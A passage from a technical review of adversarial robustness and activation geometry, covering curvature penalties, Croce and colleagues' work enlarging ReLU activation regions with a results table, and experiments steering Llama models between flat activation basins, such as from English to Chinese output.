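*The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) measures how fast a network's higher derivatives grow and penalises that growth. On MNIST and a two-dimensional toy problem, the method produced flatter functions than training for weight-space flatness did, with similar accuracy. These tasks are too easy to show how it would perform on ImageNet. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) aims for stable explanations of predictions, and reports that explicit curvature penalties make training take about four times as long. That slowdown is at least as large as the one from adversarial training in the ImageNet comparison.

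The 2024 ImageNet experiment is the strongest of these results. It shows that a penalty can come close to adversarial training but not match it.

### Enlarging activation regions

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, moved both activation region boundaries and decision boundaries. For each training image, they computed d_B, the distance to the edge of its activation region, and d_D, the distance at which the label would change if the affine function in that region applied everywhere. If d_B is 0.3 and d_D is 0.5, no perturbation shorter than 0.3 can change the label. If d_B is 0.5 and d_D is 0.3, the nearest decision boundary is exactly 0.3 away.

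They added a multiple of

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D)

to the training loss. Each term falls to zero once the distance reaches its target, γ_B or γ_D. For misclassified images they count d_D as negative, which increases the penalty. In practice, they average over several nearby boundaries of each kind, because moving only the nearest one makes training slow.

The table gives results for a small convolutional network when each pixel may change by up to 0.1 on MNIST or 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The lower figure in each range is the proven accuracy, and the upper figure is the accuracy under attack.

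| Training | MNIST clean (%) | MNIST robust (%) | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10 robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.09 | 0 to 26.0 | 75.37 | 0 to 9.0 |
| Adversarial | 99.18 | 0 to 97.0 | 72.96 | 11.5 to 47.5 |
| Larger regions | 98.35 | 94.0 | 65.39 | 39.0 to 42.5 |
| Both | 98.81 | 96.4 | 64.62 | 45.8 to 52.1 |

Larger regions definitely improved robustness over ordinary training on both datasets, but lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 10 points. It is unclear whether the resulting networks are more robust than those trained with adversarial training alone, because the robustness ranges overlap. Part of the advantage comes from larger regions making robustness easier to prove, since fewer ReLU units can switch within the allowed perturbation.

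Croce and colleagues also trained networks with only the d_D term. Comparing these with networks trained on both terms comes closer to isolating the effect of region size. Adding the d_B term raised the provable average distance to an adversarial image in all six comparisons, but the distance found by attacks rose in only three. In two of those three, both on traffic signs, the true average distance increased. For the deeper traffic-sign network, it was at least 0.64 with both terms and at most 0.48 with d_D alone.

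The proofs also show how much attacks can overstate robustness. For one traffic-sign network, Croce and colleagues knew the exact distance to the decision boundary for nearly every test image. The Carlini-Wagner attack, though strong, found perturbations at least 10% longer than necessary for 18.5% of the test images.

### Why the cause of the gain remains uncertain

Training with these penalties usually changes margins as well as flatness. Multiplying all logits by 0.1 would reduce the Jacobian norm tenfold without moving any decision boundary. But it would also reduce a margin of 4 between two classes to 0.4, raising the loss from 0.018 to 0.513. To keep both the loss and the penalty low, the network has to keep a reasonable margin while reducing its slope, which moves the decision boundary away from the image. For example, if a margin of 4 shrinks by 4 per unit of distance instead of 40,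 the boundary is 1 unit away instead of 0.1.

Robustness may therefore improve because the decision boundary is further away, regardless of how the output changes before reaching it. A better test would compare networks with equal distances to the boundary but different slopes near the image. It would also measure plateaus in the hidden layers, to connect these results with the experiments on language models.

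### Steering a language model into another basin

Steering a model with a vector v at strength s replaces the activation x with x + s·v in the input to later layers. The activation may stay in its original basin if s is small, or move past the target basin if s is large. Finlayson and colleagues predicted that steering would work best if it moved the activation to the part of the target basin where the output changes most slowly.

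One experiment steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. The steering vector was the average activation at layer 16 for Chinese Wikipedia documents minus the average for English ones. When English activations were moved in this direction with almost all context removed, the model predicted an English next token in the first basin and a Chinese one in the second.

Their adaptive method chooses a strength for each token separately:

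1. Measure the speed of the output along the steering direction and find the basin that contains the activation.
2. Move the activation to the lowest-speed point of another basin in the Chinese direction, up to a maximum strength.
3. If there is no such basin but there is one in the opposite direction, don't steer, because the output is often already Chinese.
4. If there is no other basin in either direction, use a fixed strength. This happened for fewer than 0.5% of tokens.

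They compared the method with the original steering vector and with a single strength tuned on 1,000 Wikipedia activations. They also tested an oracle, which tries different strengths for each token and keeps the best. Each test set had 10,000 tokens from either English Wikipedia or other web pages. The table gives the percentage of most likely next tokens in each script. The remaining tokens were neutral, such as punctuation.

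| Strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, other text | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.16 | 18.74 | 59.23 | 58.61 |
| Tuned, fixed | 11.18 | 8.18 | 68.07 | 74.81 |
| Adaptive | 10.55 | 6.61 | 69.10 | 77.94 |
| Oracle | 4.43 | 3.92 | 79.13 | 82.36 |

On the other web pages, the adaptive method produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens than the tuned strength. Tuning that single number had already achieved most of the improvement, and the adaptive method closed 37% of the remaining gap to the oracle. On Wikipedia, it closed only 9%. The differences were statistically significant. Even the oracle still produced some non-Chinese tokens, because some activations, mainly for unfinished words, never produced a non-English token at any strength.

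The measured flat regions therefore help predict how the model responds to an internal change. This is stronger evidence than a picture of basins, because the method set the strengths based on how fast the output changed, without checking which token each would produce. But the experiment didn't compare the method with other ways of adapting the strength. A useful control would move every activation to the same position along the steering direction. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from correcting for different starting points, not from the basins.

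Crossing a boundary at one position can also affect later text. Finlayson and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and steered only the activation at the first position of its response into a basin associated with refusals. The model refused to answer, and the activations at later positions also tended to fall in that basin.

The language test counted scripts in single next tokens, so it doesn't show whether the Chinese text would have been accurate or fluent, or whether the method would work for other tasks. It also provides little evidence about worst-case robustness to inputs, because Finlayson and colleagues chose a direction they expected to lead to Chinese and didn't look for the shortest way out of the English basin or for a prompt that would move the model out of it.
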